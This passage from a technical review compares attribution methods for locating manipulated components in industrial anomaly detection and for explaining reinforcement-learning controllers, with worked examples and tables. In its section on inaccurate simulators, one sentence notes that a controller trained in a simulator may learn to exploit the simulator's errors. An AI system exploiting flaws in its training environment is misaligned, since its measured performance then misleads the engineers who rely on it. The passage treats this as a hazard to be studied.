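The clean test shifts the past value of $x_1$ by 2 and keeps the target at zero. The squared errors are then $1^2 = 1$ for the thermometer and $1.6^2 = 2.56$ for the heater. Raw error therefore identifies the heater as the source of the anomaly, whereas a saliency map assigns all of the attribution to $x_1$, the only nonzero input.

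Suppose the thermometer in a running plant suddenly reads 2 too high. The past values are still normal, so the network predicts zero for both the thermometer and the heater. The thermometer's error is $2^2 = 4$ and the heater's is 0, so raw error immediately identifies the thermometer. The saliency map misses the jump because it multiplies the gradient by past readings, which don't include it. Raw error uses the newest reading, while the attribution methods explain a prediction the network made before that reading arrived.

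About half of the alarms came within the first 50 steps, when the network's input window still contained some normal data. The table shows the CNN's results by the delay between the start of the manipulation and the alarm. The last two columns use what Fung and colleagues call the best-guess timing, in which the input window begins exactly when the manipulation does.

| | All alarms | 0–49 steps | 50–99 steps | 100 steps or more | Ideal window, detected | Ideal window, missed |
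|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 103 | 52 | 10 | 41 | 103 | 53 |
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

LEMNA's poor overall average comes almost entirely from the early alarms, where its performance was close to guessing. All three attribution methods did well when the alarm came between 50 and 99 steps, but there were only ten such cases.

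Late alarms cause a different problem, because by then the plant has reacted and spread the disturbance. One SWaT attack set a chemical sensor, AIT504, to a false value, which made the reverse-osmosis unit begin to shut down. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had drifted from their expected values. An attribution method that explains the total error at that point has to distinguish the manipulated sensor from the readings that changed as a result.

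The figures support this account for the saliency map and SHAP, which were worse after 100 steps than between 50 and 99, but not for raw error, which did best on the CNN's latest alarms. However, each column contains different manipulations, and those that take long to detect may differ in other ways too.

The ideal window removes that difficulty by using the same cases for each method. LEMNA then improved to 0.112 for the CNN, 0.083 for the GRU and 0.107 for the LSTM, clearly ahead of raw error at 0.164, 0.146 and 0.177. The saliency map and SHAP only roughly matched raw error. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw error when the window starts with the anomaly, but their results show this only for LEMNA.

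Control room operators do not know when a manipulation began, so they cannot choose this window at the time of an alarm, but an engineer reviewing stored records after an incident sometimes can. The last column is encouraging for that purpose, because LEMNA located manipulations that the detector had missed about as well as those it had caught.

### On/off actuators and a combined method

Results also depended on what was manipulated. The next table covers all 156 manipulations with the ideal window and gives the range across the three networks.

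| | Sensors | Actuators with continuous positions | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.15–0.16 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Saliency map | 0.16–0.20 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.28–0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.15–0.18 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.28–0.33 |
| LEMNA | 0.08–0.09 | 0.03 | 0.25–0.29 |

Every method did badly on pumps and valves that are either on or off. Fung and colleagues attribute this to methods that treat the two states as points on a continuous scale. A gradient, for example, estimates the effect of opening a valve slightly more, but these valves can only be open or closed. The clean test also treats the states as continuous, so a method can pass it without ever having explained a real change between on and off. If closed is 0 and open is 1, a valve that is open 90% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3. A shift of two standard deviations then moves it from 0 to 0.6 or from 1 to 1.6,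 and neither is a position it can take.

Because raw error did relatively well on sensors and at early alarms, and the attribution methods on continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They added up the normalised raw error $e_j$, saliency score $m_j$ and LEMNA score $l_j$:

$$s_j = e_j + \beta\,(m_j + l_j)$$

For sensors $\beta$ is 1, and for actuators it is larger. With the CNN, the best values lay between 1.5 and 3.25 for all three plants. The researchers recommend 2.5, with scores computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. At most time steps, including at the timing available in practice, the combination ranked the manipulated component higher than any single method. The researchers chose and evaluated $\beta$ on the same cases, which may exaggerate the benefit of the extra weight. But a plain average with $\beta = 1$ also beat the individual methods, so combining them seems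 worthwhile even without tuning.

### Simulated plant or real plant

The study's design does not suggest that the reversal happened because methods that work on simulated data fail in a real plant. For SWaT and WADI, the clean test used networks trained on real data and windows of real readings, so no process simulator was involved. In the realistic test, more than half of the detected manipulations were simulated (55 of 103 for the CNN, 58 of 86 for the GRU and 64 of 113 for the LSTM), and in those cases the detector had learned from the same simulator that produced the manipulation.

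Fung and colleagues do not give the average for each method and plant separately. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) do so for the two water systems in a partial replication, *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*. They trained an LSTM of the same size, averaged the attributions over the 50 steps after each alarm, and scored them by AvgRank.

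| | SWaT: AvgRank; right component first | WADI: AvgRank; right component first |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.29; 6% | 0.15; 71% |
| LEMNA | 0.30; 6% | 0.12; 70% |
| LIME | 0.36; 0% | 0.37; 0% |

If LEMNA did equally well on the real cases in the 2024 study, its pooled average of 0.236 for the LSTM implies an average on the simulated cases of

$$\frac{113 \times 0.236 - 34 \times 0.30 - 15 \times 0.12}{64} \approx 0.23$$

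That is about as poor as its average on the real cases, roughly 0.25. The estimate is crude, because the timing differed between the studies and the WADI figures leave out attacks on several components. Still, it fits the view that LEMNA's performance fell mainly because the clean test lacked a reacting plant and badly timed alarms, both of which a simulator can supply.

This simulator could not supply an on/off actuator. All 33 simulated actuator manipulations shifted a continuous position, so the on/off cases must have come from the water systems. The large difference between the two kinds of actuator is therefore partly a difference between simulated and real plants. If Fung and colleagues had tested only on Tennessee Eastman, LEMNA's 0.03 on actuators would have suggested that the problem was solved, which would have badly misled an engineer at a plant with many on/off pumps.

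Results also differ between the two real water systems. SHAP put the right component first in 71% of the WADI cases and 6% of the SWaT cases. The WADI figure is imprecise because it is based on at most 14 attacks, but a gap this large is hard to explain by chance. A good result at one real plant therefore does not guarantee a good result at another, even when both treat or distribute water. Avdalović and colleagues did not include raw error in their comparison, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the reversal.

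### Tests on the water systems since 2025

Later studies have mostly tried to improve on SHAP. *ShaTS* (2025) introduces a Shapley method that scores a component's whole history, or a whole stage of the plant, as one unit. When attackers manipulated pump P102 in SWaT, both this method and ordinary SHAP ranked the pump first, but the new method gave it 82% of the credit and ordinary SHAP only 12%. For an attack on valve MV101, neither method ranked the valve in its top three, but both pointed to the level sensor and the flow meter in the same stage, which would still send someone to the right part of the plant. For an attack on valve MV504, in stage 5, the new method at least ranked the correct stage first, while ordinary SHAP favoured stage 1.

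Mishra and colleagues changed the comparison instead. To score a sensor, they replace its readings with those from the three most similar normal periods, judging similarity by the other sensors' readings. This resembles the observational form of SHAP, which also takes values for absent inputs from matching cases. On SWaT, their ten top-ranked sensors included 69% of the true causes on average, against 60% for *ShaTS* and 14% for Kernel SHAP. A random ten out of 51 would include 20%, so Kernel SHAP did worse than guessing in this experiment. Mishra and colleagues did not compare their method with raw error either, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler rule would have achieved.

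In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (September 2026), Muhammad, Pham and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a new test of the simple rule. They ranked signals by how far they departed from their normal level. This measure is related to raw error but needs no predictive network. The established version of the ranking put the true cause first in 21% of the WADI cases, 19% of the SWaT cases and none of 48 faults in building ventilation and heating data. The cause was among the 15 signals that had risen most in 64% of the WADI cases, 53% of the SWaT cases and 35% of the building faults. In 43 of the 53 failures, the cause's own signal had switched state, fallen or not changed at all.

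These failures confirm that on/off components need separate treatment. When Muhammad and colleagues reserved places on the list for signals that changed early and for components that had switched state, the share of SWaT causes in the top ten rose from 44% to 61%. Timing again affected the results, with a five-minute error in the assumed start of the fault lowering the share of SWaT causes on the list by 17 to 22 percentage points.

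They also gave a language model, gpt-oss-120b, the evidence for each candidate and a short description of the plant. Even with the true cause guaranteed to be among the 15 candidates, the model ranked it first in only 27% of SWaT cases, compared with 20% for the best conventional method. Stronger language models may do better, but a model that only reorders the list cannot recover a cause that is missing from it.

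### How accurate a list has to be

Whether an AvgRank of 0.15 is good enough depends on how people use the ranking. Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners, including security engineers, a consultant and a supervisor of ground control for unmanned vehicles, to rate hypothetical lists of components from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list's error rate is the chance that it omits the manipulated component.

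| Components shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70%: 1.29 | 40%: 2.00 | 20%: 2.86 |
| 5 | 50%: 1.57 | 30%: 2.57 | 10%: 4.14 |
| 10 | 40%: 1.57 | 20%: 2.86 | 5%: 4.29 |
| 20 | 30%: 2.14 | 10%: 3.14 | 5%: 4.43 |
| All 34 | – | – | 0%: 2.43 |

The complete list always includes the component responsible but scored only 2.43, so people want the system to narrow the search. They accept a longer list if it is more reliable. One participant preferred a list of up to ten sensors with very few errors to a shorter list with many errors. At an error rate of 10%, a list of five components scored a full point higher than a list of twenty. Part of that gap may come from how the questions were posed, since 10% was the lowest error rate offered for five components but the middle one for twenty.

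The high error rates roughly match those of raw error on SWaT with the LSTM at the time of the alarm, so raw error would rate between "not at all" and "slightly" useful. The medium rates roughly match those of the combined method, which reached "moderately useful" only when the list had 20 components. To be rated "very useful", a list of ten would probably have to miss the true cause in no more than 5 to 10% of cases. Mishra and colleagues' method still missed 31% of true causes on SWaT with a list of that length. Seven people rating hypothetical lists cannot set an industry standard, but the gap between 31% and 10% is large enough that a somewhat different sample would hardly close it.

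In a follow-up study, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners, many of whom struggle more with diagnosing alarms than with detecting anomalies. That makes attribution a reasonable place to apply AI. But the practitioners also described limited data collection and little trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend pilot projects that let staff try out a model and see how it behaves before relying on it.

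## Explaining a learned controller

The models so far predicted a quantity or raised an alarm, and a person decided what to do. A controller, also called a policy, maps the plant's state directly to an action, such as a heater setting. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tests a neural network's actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network to increase the reward.

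A predicted carbon content can be checked against a measured one, but a controller's action has no such target, because plant records don't contain the action the controller should have taken. The model ground truth is therefore the only reference for which inputs drive the action. The controller also runs in closed loop, so its past actions affect its present inputs.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to treat the controller like any other model and apply SHAP with the state as input and the action as output. This estimates how much each state variable contributed to the action, but people easily mistake the result for an answer to a different question about the controller.

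### Action, outcome and prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three questions: why the controller took this action, what each input does for the result, and what each input contributes to a forecast of the result. Their framework, SVERL, gives each question its own Shapley value. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $x$, and let the return $G$ be the sum of future rewards. When the controller knows only the inputs in a set $S$, the three quantities to divide up are

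$$v_{\text{act}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{out}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\big[G \,\big|\, X_0 = x\big], \qquad v_{\text{pred}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first and third averages run over the states the controller visits in operation. In the second average, $\pi_S$ is a modified controller that acts on partial information whenever the plant is in state $x$ and normally in all other states. $\hat V$ is an estimate of the return, made by the controller's own software or by an observer. If the action is a continuous quantity such as heating power, the average action replaces the probability.

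The simplest example is a self-driving car that passes two road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The first sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for every turn and earns 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map.

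| Question | First sign: arrow; distance | Second sign: arrow; distance |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.25; 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0; 0 | 2.5; 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25; −0.25 | 0.25; 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns but has no effect on the result, so its outcome attributions are zero. Its prediction attributions are negative because the expected score at the first junction is 8 points, below the average of 8.5 over the two junctions.

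The distance gets 0.25, half the credit for the action, although the car follows only the arrows. This again results from using the observational form of the Shapley value. Each distance occurs with only one arrow, so the distance is enough to guess the turn. The interventional form would give 0.5 to the arrow and 0 to the distance. Beechey and colleagues prefer the observational form, for the usual reason that the interventional form uses impossible states, and add that trained networks usually make some use of every input. The 0.25 would still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a false distance could misdirect the car.

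Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the estimated return, which explains only the prediction, not the outcome. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square has a prediction attribution of zero. The outcome attributions, however, identify the two opposing marks that the player must block to avoid losing. Similarly, if a tank controller earns its reward only by holding the temperature and always succeeds, its predicted return is constant. SHAP applied to that prediction would give the thermometer zero attribution, even if the controller could not work without it.

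Only the outcome attribution requires a model of the plant. When information is withheld from the controller, it may act differently, and determining how the plant would respond requires a simulator, an experiment, or stored records that happen to cover the altered actions. The action and prediction attributions need only the network and a sample of visited states. That sample must come from closed-loop operation under the same controller, so before commissioning it must also come from a simulator.

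Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's action attribution averages exactly zero over the states the controller visits, because positive and negative departures from the average cancel out. A ranking of inputs for the whole operation therefore has to use absolute values or a different set of states.

### A controller whose rule is known

An engineer can create a known answer by explaining a controller whose rule is already on paper. Take

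$$u = -2x_1 - x_2$$

The action's sensitivities are the controller's gains, $-2$ and $-1$, in every state. At the point $(2, 3)$ the action is $-7$, and the two inputs contribute $-4$ and $-3$ relative to a baseline of zero.

The other two questions need a plant and a reward. Suppose the next deviation from the target will be $e = 2x_1 + x_2 + u$, the reward is $-e^2$, and only the next step counts. The inputs are independent with a mean of zero. With both readings the controller cancels the deviation completely. With neither it does nothing, and the reward is $-49$. With $x_1$ alone it acts by $-4$ and the reward is $-9$, and with $x_2$ alone it acts by $-3$ and the reward is $-16$. Averaging over the two orders gives

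$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(-9+49) + (0+16)\big] = 28, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(-16+49) + (0+9)\big] = 21.$$

| Known answer at $(2, 3)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the action | −2 | −1 |
| Contribution to the action | −4 | −3 |
| Contribution to the outcome | 28 | 21 |
| Contribution to the prediction | 0 | 0 |

Now let $x_2$ push the plant the other way, so that $e = 2x_1 - x_2 + u$. The controller and the first two rows stay the same. The outcome contributions become $-20$ and $-15$, because the controller's response to each reading now makes the deviation worse. Action attributions alone could not show that this controller is wrong for its plant.

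The engineer should run the test twice, first on the rule itself and then on a neural network trained to imitate it. Errors in the first run come from the attribution method. Additional errors in the second come from the network, which may have learned a different rule, as the steelworks' model did.

Adding an actuator limit makes the rule more realistic. Suppose the action cannot go below $-5$. The controller is then at its limit at $(2, 3)$, and both sensitivities are zero because a slightly different reading would not change the action. The Shapley contributions from a baseline of zero are $-3$ and $-2$. An operator who saw only the sensitivities might conclude that neither reading mattered, even though together they had driven the actuator to its limit.

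### Recovering the goals of a predictive controller

Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, ran a known-controller test for a different kind of explanation. Instead of scoring inputs, their method looks for the goals that the controller's behaviour implies. They tested it on a predictive controller, which at each step plans actions over the next $T$ steps, carries out the first and plans again. Its plan minimises

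$$\sum_k \big(x_k^\top Q\, x_k + u_k^\top R\, u_k\big),$$

where $Q$ sets the penalty for deviations and $R$ the penalty for control effort. The researchers knew both matrices but treated the controller as unknown. They recorded 30 simulated runs of 30 steps each and searched for the weights that best reproduced them, a technique called inverse optimal control.

| | Weight on state 1 | Weight on state 2 | Weights on the two actions |
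|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1; 1 |
| Recovered, $T = 10$ | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.988; 1.012 |
| Recovered, $T = 5$ | 0.014 | 0.041 | 1.060; 0.949 |

The recovered weights are close to the true ones when the planning horizon is ten steps. When it is five steps, they are far too small and in reverse order. Yet a controller built from the five-step weights followed the recorded runs more closely than one built from the true weights.

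The recovered weights are those of a controller that plans over the whole 30-step run, but a short-sighted controller with different weights can act the same way. For the plant $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, a controller that looks one step ahead and weights deviation and effort equally chooses $u = -0.5x$. A controller that plans over an infinite horizon and gives deviation half the weight of effort makes the same choice, so the two cannot be told apart from their behaviour. Even with the right horizon, doubling both weights changes nothing, so only their ratio can be recovered from behaviour. The gain of $-0.5$ is the same for both controllers and easy to recover.

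Porcari and colleagues' second test was a pendulum. They set the controller's cost to put weights of 1,000 on the angle and 100 on the speed, with no coupling between them. Near the upright position, the method returned weights of 11.7 and 28.3 and a coupling of 18.2. They take the coupling as a sign that the controller responds to the two states jointly, and say that it describes the cost being optimised more accurately. But the cost they had set contained no coupling. The recovered weights summarise well how the controller behaves near one position, but they are a poor guide to the cost its designer specified.

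Goals also leave out constraints, which often explain a predictive controller's actions. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) describes a greenhouse at 22 °C, with an upper limit of 25 °C, where the controller starts cooling because the sun would otherwise heat the greenhouse to 28 °C three steps later. An attribution limited to current readings cannot show this reason. The paper's method removes the action, solves the control problem again and checks whether the system would break a limit. This requires access to the controller's equations, so it does not work on a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning.

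They also compared several methods by how well each explanation matched an answer written by people. In the greenhouse, their own method scored 0.478, inverse optimal control 0.354, LIME 0.311 and SHAP 0.304. Tuning thresholds to the particular plant raised their score to about 0.88. SHAP and LIME also scored lower than their method in the other two cases, a building and the Tennessee Eastman process. The paper calls the Tennessee Eastman data operational, but the dataset it cites is simulated. A written answer is a weaker reference than a computed one. When experts separately rated the accuracy of explanations, their agreement was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

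### From a simple rule to a trained network

Success on $u = -2x_1 - x_2$ does not show that a method will succeed on a network trained by reinforcement learning, because nearly every attribution method can handle a weighted sum. A trained network can switch abruptly between actions and respond arbitrarily in states that were rare in training. The predictive controllers above are a harder test than a linear rule, but they still follow equations that someone chose.

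An exact answer is still possible for a small network. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states. They computed its exact SVERL values and used them to score a fast approximation. The mean squared error of the outcome attributions fell below 0.01, or a typical error of less than 0.1. Errors built up because the outcome calculation uses approximate action probabilities, and the Shapley values are then calculated from the approximate outcomes.

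The largest version of the game had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, too many for an exact calculation. The approximation still converged, and one sample explanation looked sensible. However, convergence shows only that the second network has learned to reproduce what the first one supplies, and Beechey and Şimşek state that it does not measure accuracy. Their method also does not yet handle continuous states, such as temperatures and pressures, for which it is hard to estimate how often the controller visits each state.

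### The compressed-air controller

The most fully described industrial case is from December 2025. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. The factory has three 30-kilowatt compressors, one of which runs at a fixed speed, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The simulator is based on the ideal gas law and updates the tank pressure $p$ at each step by

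$$p(t + \Delta t) = p(t) + \frac{\Delta V\, p(t)}{V_{\text{storage}}},$$

where $\Delta V$ is the volume of air supplied minus the volume consumed. The controller learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward penalised electricity costs, excess pressure and frequent switching. On the recorded demand of one representative day, the controller kept the pressure lower than the installed control system had, and used about 4% less energy. The study leaves other days and a trial on the real compressors to later work.

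The researchers first tested the controller on hand-made states, with the pressure fixed between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and the forecast demand rising from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At low pressure, the output rose with demand, in steps where another compressor came on. They then averaged the size of the gradients over 800 random states and computed SHAP values for 120 random states against a background of 1,024. Gradients and SHAP both ranked pressure first in every configuration, and the first forecast value usually came second. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the forecast, while the gradients ranked it below.

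Bezold and colleagues judged the attributions by whether they made physical sense and whether the methods agreed, and scored none against a known answer. An attribution is plausible if it matches what an engineer expects a good controller to use, but it is correct only if it matches what this controller does use. Plausible and correct attributions are the same for a good controller but differ for a faulty one, where an explanation is most needed.

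In one such case from the study, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 first for a network trained for only five rounds. According to the caption, SHAP had "incorrectly identified" this input as the most relevant. But a barely trained network may well depend more on that level than on pressure. If this one did, SHAP's ranking was correct and the fault was in the controller. A method that ranked pressure first would then have looked better but hidden the fault.

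Computing exact Shapley values could have settled the question. This configuration has seven inputs, so there are 128 subsets of them. With the background of 1,024 states, the exact values take about 131,000 evaluations of a small network per explained state, which is little work for a computer. The hand-made states could also have served as a numerical check, because they show directly how far the action moves when one input changes.

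Two other difficulties would remain even with exact values. First, the states were random combinations of pressure, forecast and compressor levels, not states from operation, so the rankings may give weight to situations that never occur in the factory. Second, SHAP explained the sum of all the compressor settings. An input that raises one compressor by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3 receives no attribution for this, although distributing the load is a large part of what the controller does. That may be one reason why the compressor levels seemed unimportant, a finding the researchers leave open. Separate attributions for each compressor would show whether it is.

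The researchers could also use the simulator to test how the controller's readings affect outcomes. The simulator's pressure equation is simple enough to differentiate by hand, and they could rerun a day with one reading hidden from the controller to see how much energy use and pressure control depend on that reading.

### Decision trees that imitate a controller

Another approach is to train a decision tree to copy the controller's actions and then read the tree. *LC-Opt* (2025) did this for liquid cooling in data centres. It reports that the tree for a cooling tower splits first on the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach, and then on the temperature of the water leaving the tower. Both splits fit the thermodynamics of cooling towers. But the tree is up to 17 levels deep, and a full tree of that depth would have 131,072 endpoints, too many for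 anyone to read.

A sensible decision tree is weak evidence about the controller it was trained to imitate. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a decision tree and a random forest to imitate a PPO controller that reconnects equipment in substations. It measured importance in all three by shuffling one input at a time. The PPO controller depended most on the loading of line 11, while both copies depended most on which busbar (a common conductor in a substation) element 8 was connected to.

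According to the study, this is not necessarily a flaw. Operators think about switching in terms of connections, so they may find the tree easier to audit, although its rules might fail when the same connections occur under different electrical loads. That is a reasonable trade-off if the tree replaces the original controller, but if the PPO controller still chooses the actions, the tree can mislead an auditor. For example, a false reading from line 11 could change the controller's action even though, judging from the tree, the reading hardly matters.

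### Fidelity and stability without a known answer

When no exact answer is available, researchers can still run fidelity and stability checks. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, provide a standard set of such tests for controllers that play computer games. Two of the fidelity measures replace inputs with zero and count how often the action stays the same. After the most important inputs are masked, few actions should survive (AIM, lower is better). After the least important ones are masked, most should (AUM, higher is better). Two further measures add a little random noise to the important inputs (PGI, higher is better) or to the unimportant ones (PGU, lower is better) and record the change in the network's output:

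$$\mathrm{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the state with noise added. The stability measure, RIS, is the largest ratio of the relative change in an explanation to the relative change in the input, so lower is better.

The table gives the results for Cart Pole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart.

| Method | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ | RIS ↓ |
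|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP, the benchmark's own method, fits decision trees to records of states and actions and explains the trees. It is clearly the best in the masking test, but in the noise test, perturbing the inputs it ranks as unimportant changes the output more than perturbing those it ranks as important. LIME does poorly in the masking test but nearly as well as the others in the noise test. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker noise results to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces. Another possible reason is that the tests measure different things. Setting the pole's angle to zero gives the controller the reading for an upright pole,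 which is a large change, whereas adding a little noise measures something closer to sensitivity. The benchmark has no known answer, so it cannot show which ranking is correct.

All of these measures also stop at the next action, without continuing the game to measure how much the changed action worsens the result. At the car's first junction, masking the sign could change the turn and count as strong evidence that the sign is important, even though the car would arrive just as soon. Stability is a weak test here, as it was for predictions, because an explanation can be stable and wrong.

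The paper's best evidence for TabularSHAP is that it helped engineers fix a bug in a commercial fighting game. Computer-controlled players kept repeating an attack when they should have followed it with a special move. The attribution pointed to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers found that a programming error was setting this input wrongly. After they corrected it, the players learned the combination.

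## When the simulator is inaccurate

A simulator's derivatives are the right answer for that simulator. If an engineer trains a network on data from the simulated furnace and scores its attributions against the simulator's derivatives, the test is fair even if the real furnace behaves differently, because the data and the answer come from the same equations. Simulator error, meaning any difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real plant's, becomes a problem when someone applies the result to the plant. This problem is separate from the missing feedback and bad timing that eliminated the attribution methods' lead in the alarm study.

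Simulator error can affect an explanation in four ways. The known answer may be wrong for the plant. The background distribution may differ from the plant's data. The simulated plant may react to a changed action differently from the real plant, and outcome attributions depend on that reaction. A controller trained in the simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Accurate outputs, wrong sensitivities

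Engineers usually validate a simulator by comparing its outputs with plant records, but a close match guarantees little about the slopes. Let $P$ be the plant and $F$ the simulator, and suppose that

$$F(x) = P(x) + 0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

The simulated output is never off by more than 0.01, but the error in its slope is $100\cos(10{,}000\,x)$, which reaches 100. If the plant's true sensitivity is 2, the simulator's "known" answer can be anywhere from $-98$ to $102$.

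The missing piece of information is the curvature. For an error $e(x)$ that vanishes at both ends of the range, integration by parts gives

$$\|e'\| \le \sqrt{\|e\|\,\|e''\|},$$

where the bars denote the root-mean-square size over the range. The ripple has an amplitude of 0.01 and a curvature of up to a million, and the geometric mean of the two is 100. If an engineer could be sure that the curvature error was at most 1, the same output error would allow a slope error of only 0.1.

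Equations for heat and mass balances rarely produce such ripples, but a neural network fitted to them can. Computing exact Shapley values for the furnace simulator would take days per state, so a steelworks might train a neural network as a fast emulator and compute the known answers from that. Palar and colleagues point out that an emulator adds another layer of uncertainty between the inputs and the physical response. Automatic differentiation does not help, because it gives the exact slope of the network even where the network fits the simulator badly.

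In *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) tested their fitting method on 120 physics equations. Compared with ordinary networks and the usual training algorithm, it reduced the typical error by a factor of 2,100 for the outputs, 1,400 for the slopes and 780 for the second derivatives. The slopes therefore improved somewhat less than the outputs.

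Another remedy is to train the emulator on the simulator's derivatives as well as its outputs. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\|u_i - \hat u_i\|^2 + \|J_i - \hat J_i\|^2\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is the simulator's output, $J_i$ its derivative, and the hats mark the emulator's versions. They also prove that when engineers use an emulator to search for the best settings, their bound on the error of the result includes the emulator's derivative error as well as its output error. Their training method brings the emulator closer to the simulator, but it copies the simulator's own errors too.

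Smooth errors can do as much harm as ripples. In the steelworks' records the two settings always moved in step, so a simulator tuned to those records could end up as $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. It matches every record perfectly, although the furnace follows $2x_1 + x_2$. If the steelworks then uses it to judge a model trained on plant data, the total error has three parts:

$$\Phi - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\Phi - \nabla f)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{(\nabla f - \nabla P)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(\nabla P - \nabla F)}_{\text{simulator}}$$

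For the gradient of the model $3x_1$, the parts of the error due to the method, the model and the simulator are $(0, 0)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$. Testing against the simulator therefore overstates the model's error by half. Under the same test, a perfect attribution of a perfect model, $(2, 1)$, would also count as wrong. The engineer can compute the method's error from the model alone, but needs measurements on the plant to separate the model's error from the simulator's.

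### A background that differs from the plant's data

SHAP can give a wrong ranking even if the simulator's equations are exact. Take the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$. If the simulator draws both settings evenly around zero, the contributions are $(4, 3)$. Suppose the crew in the plant keeps $x_1$ near 1.5 and $x_2$ near zero. Measured from the plant's own average, the contributions are

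$$2\,(2 - 1.5) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 3,$$

which reverses the order. The sensitivities remain $(2, 1)$. In a nonlinear model they could change too, because a network trained on differently distributed data may learn different slopes.

For an existing plant, unrealistic input settings are the easiest error to reduce, because the engineer can run the simulator on recorded settings instead of random ones. Recorded settings are correlated, which makes the test harder, as it should be. This remedy does not work for a new controller, which has no operating records yet.

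### A ranking that reverses in the plant

A controller watches two independent deviations from target, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has a separate actuator for each. Without control, each deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step. The controller's rule is

$$u_1 = -0.4\,x_1, \qquad u_2 = -0.2\,x_2.$$

In the simulator each actuator does exactly what the controller commands, so the deviations shrink by factors of $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ and $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. In the plant the first actuator has only a quarter of its simulated effect, perhaps because of a fouled heat exchanger, so the first factor becomes $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the second is still 0.7.

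A deviation that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor $a$ has a summed squared deviation of

$$1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - a^2}.$$

| At the state $(1, 1)$ | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to its actuator's action, simulator and plant | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Summed squared deviation, simulator | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Summed squared deviation, plant | 2.78 | 1.96 |
| Value of the reading to the outcome, simulator | 0.75 | 0.63 |
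| Value of the reading to the outcome, plant | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The action attributions still hold in the plant because the controller and its gains are the same as in the simulator. But the second deviation worsens the outcome more than the first in the simulator, and less in the plant. An engineer who relied on the simulated figures would look for improvements in the wrong part of the process.

The last two rows give outcome attributions, calculated by hiding one reading at the current state. Without the first reading, the controller does nothing about $x_1$ for one step, so the next deviation is 0.9 instead of 0.5 in the simulator or 0.8 in the plant. This ranking also reverses, but in the opposite direction. The first sensor is more valuable than the second in the simulator but less valuable in the plant, where the controller can do little with its reading.

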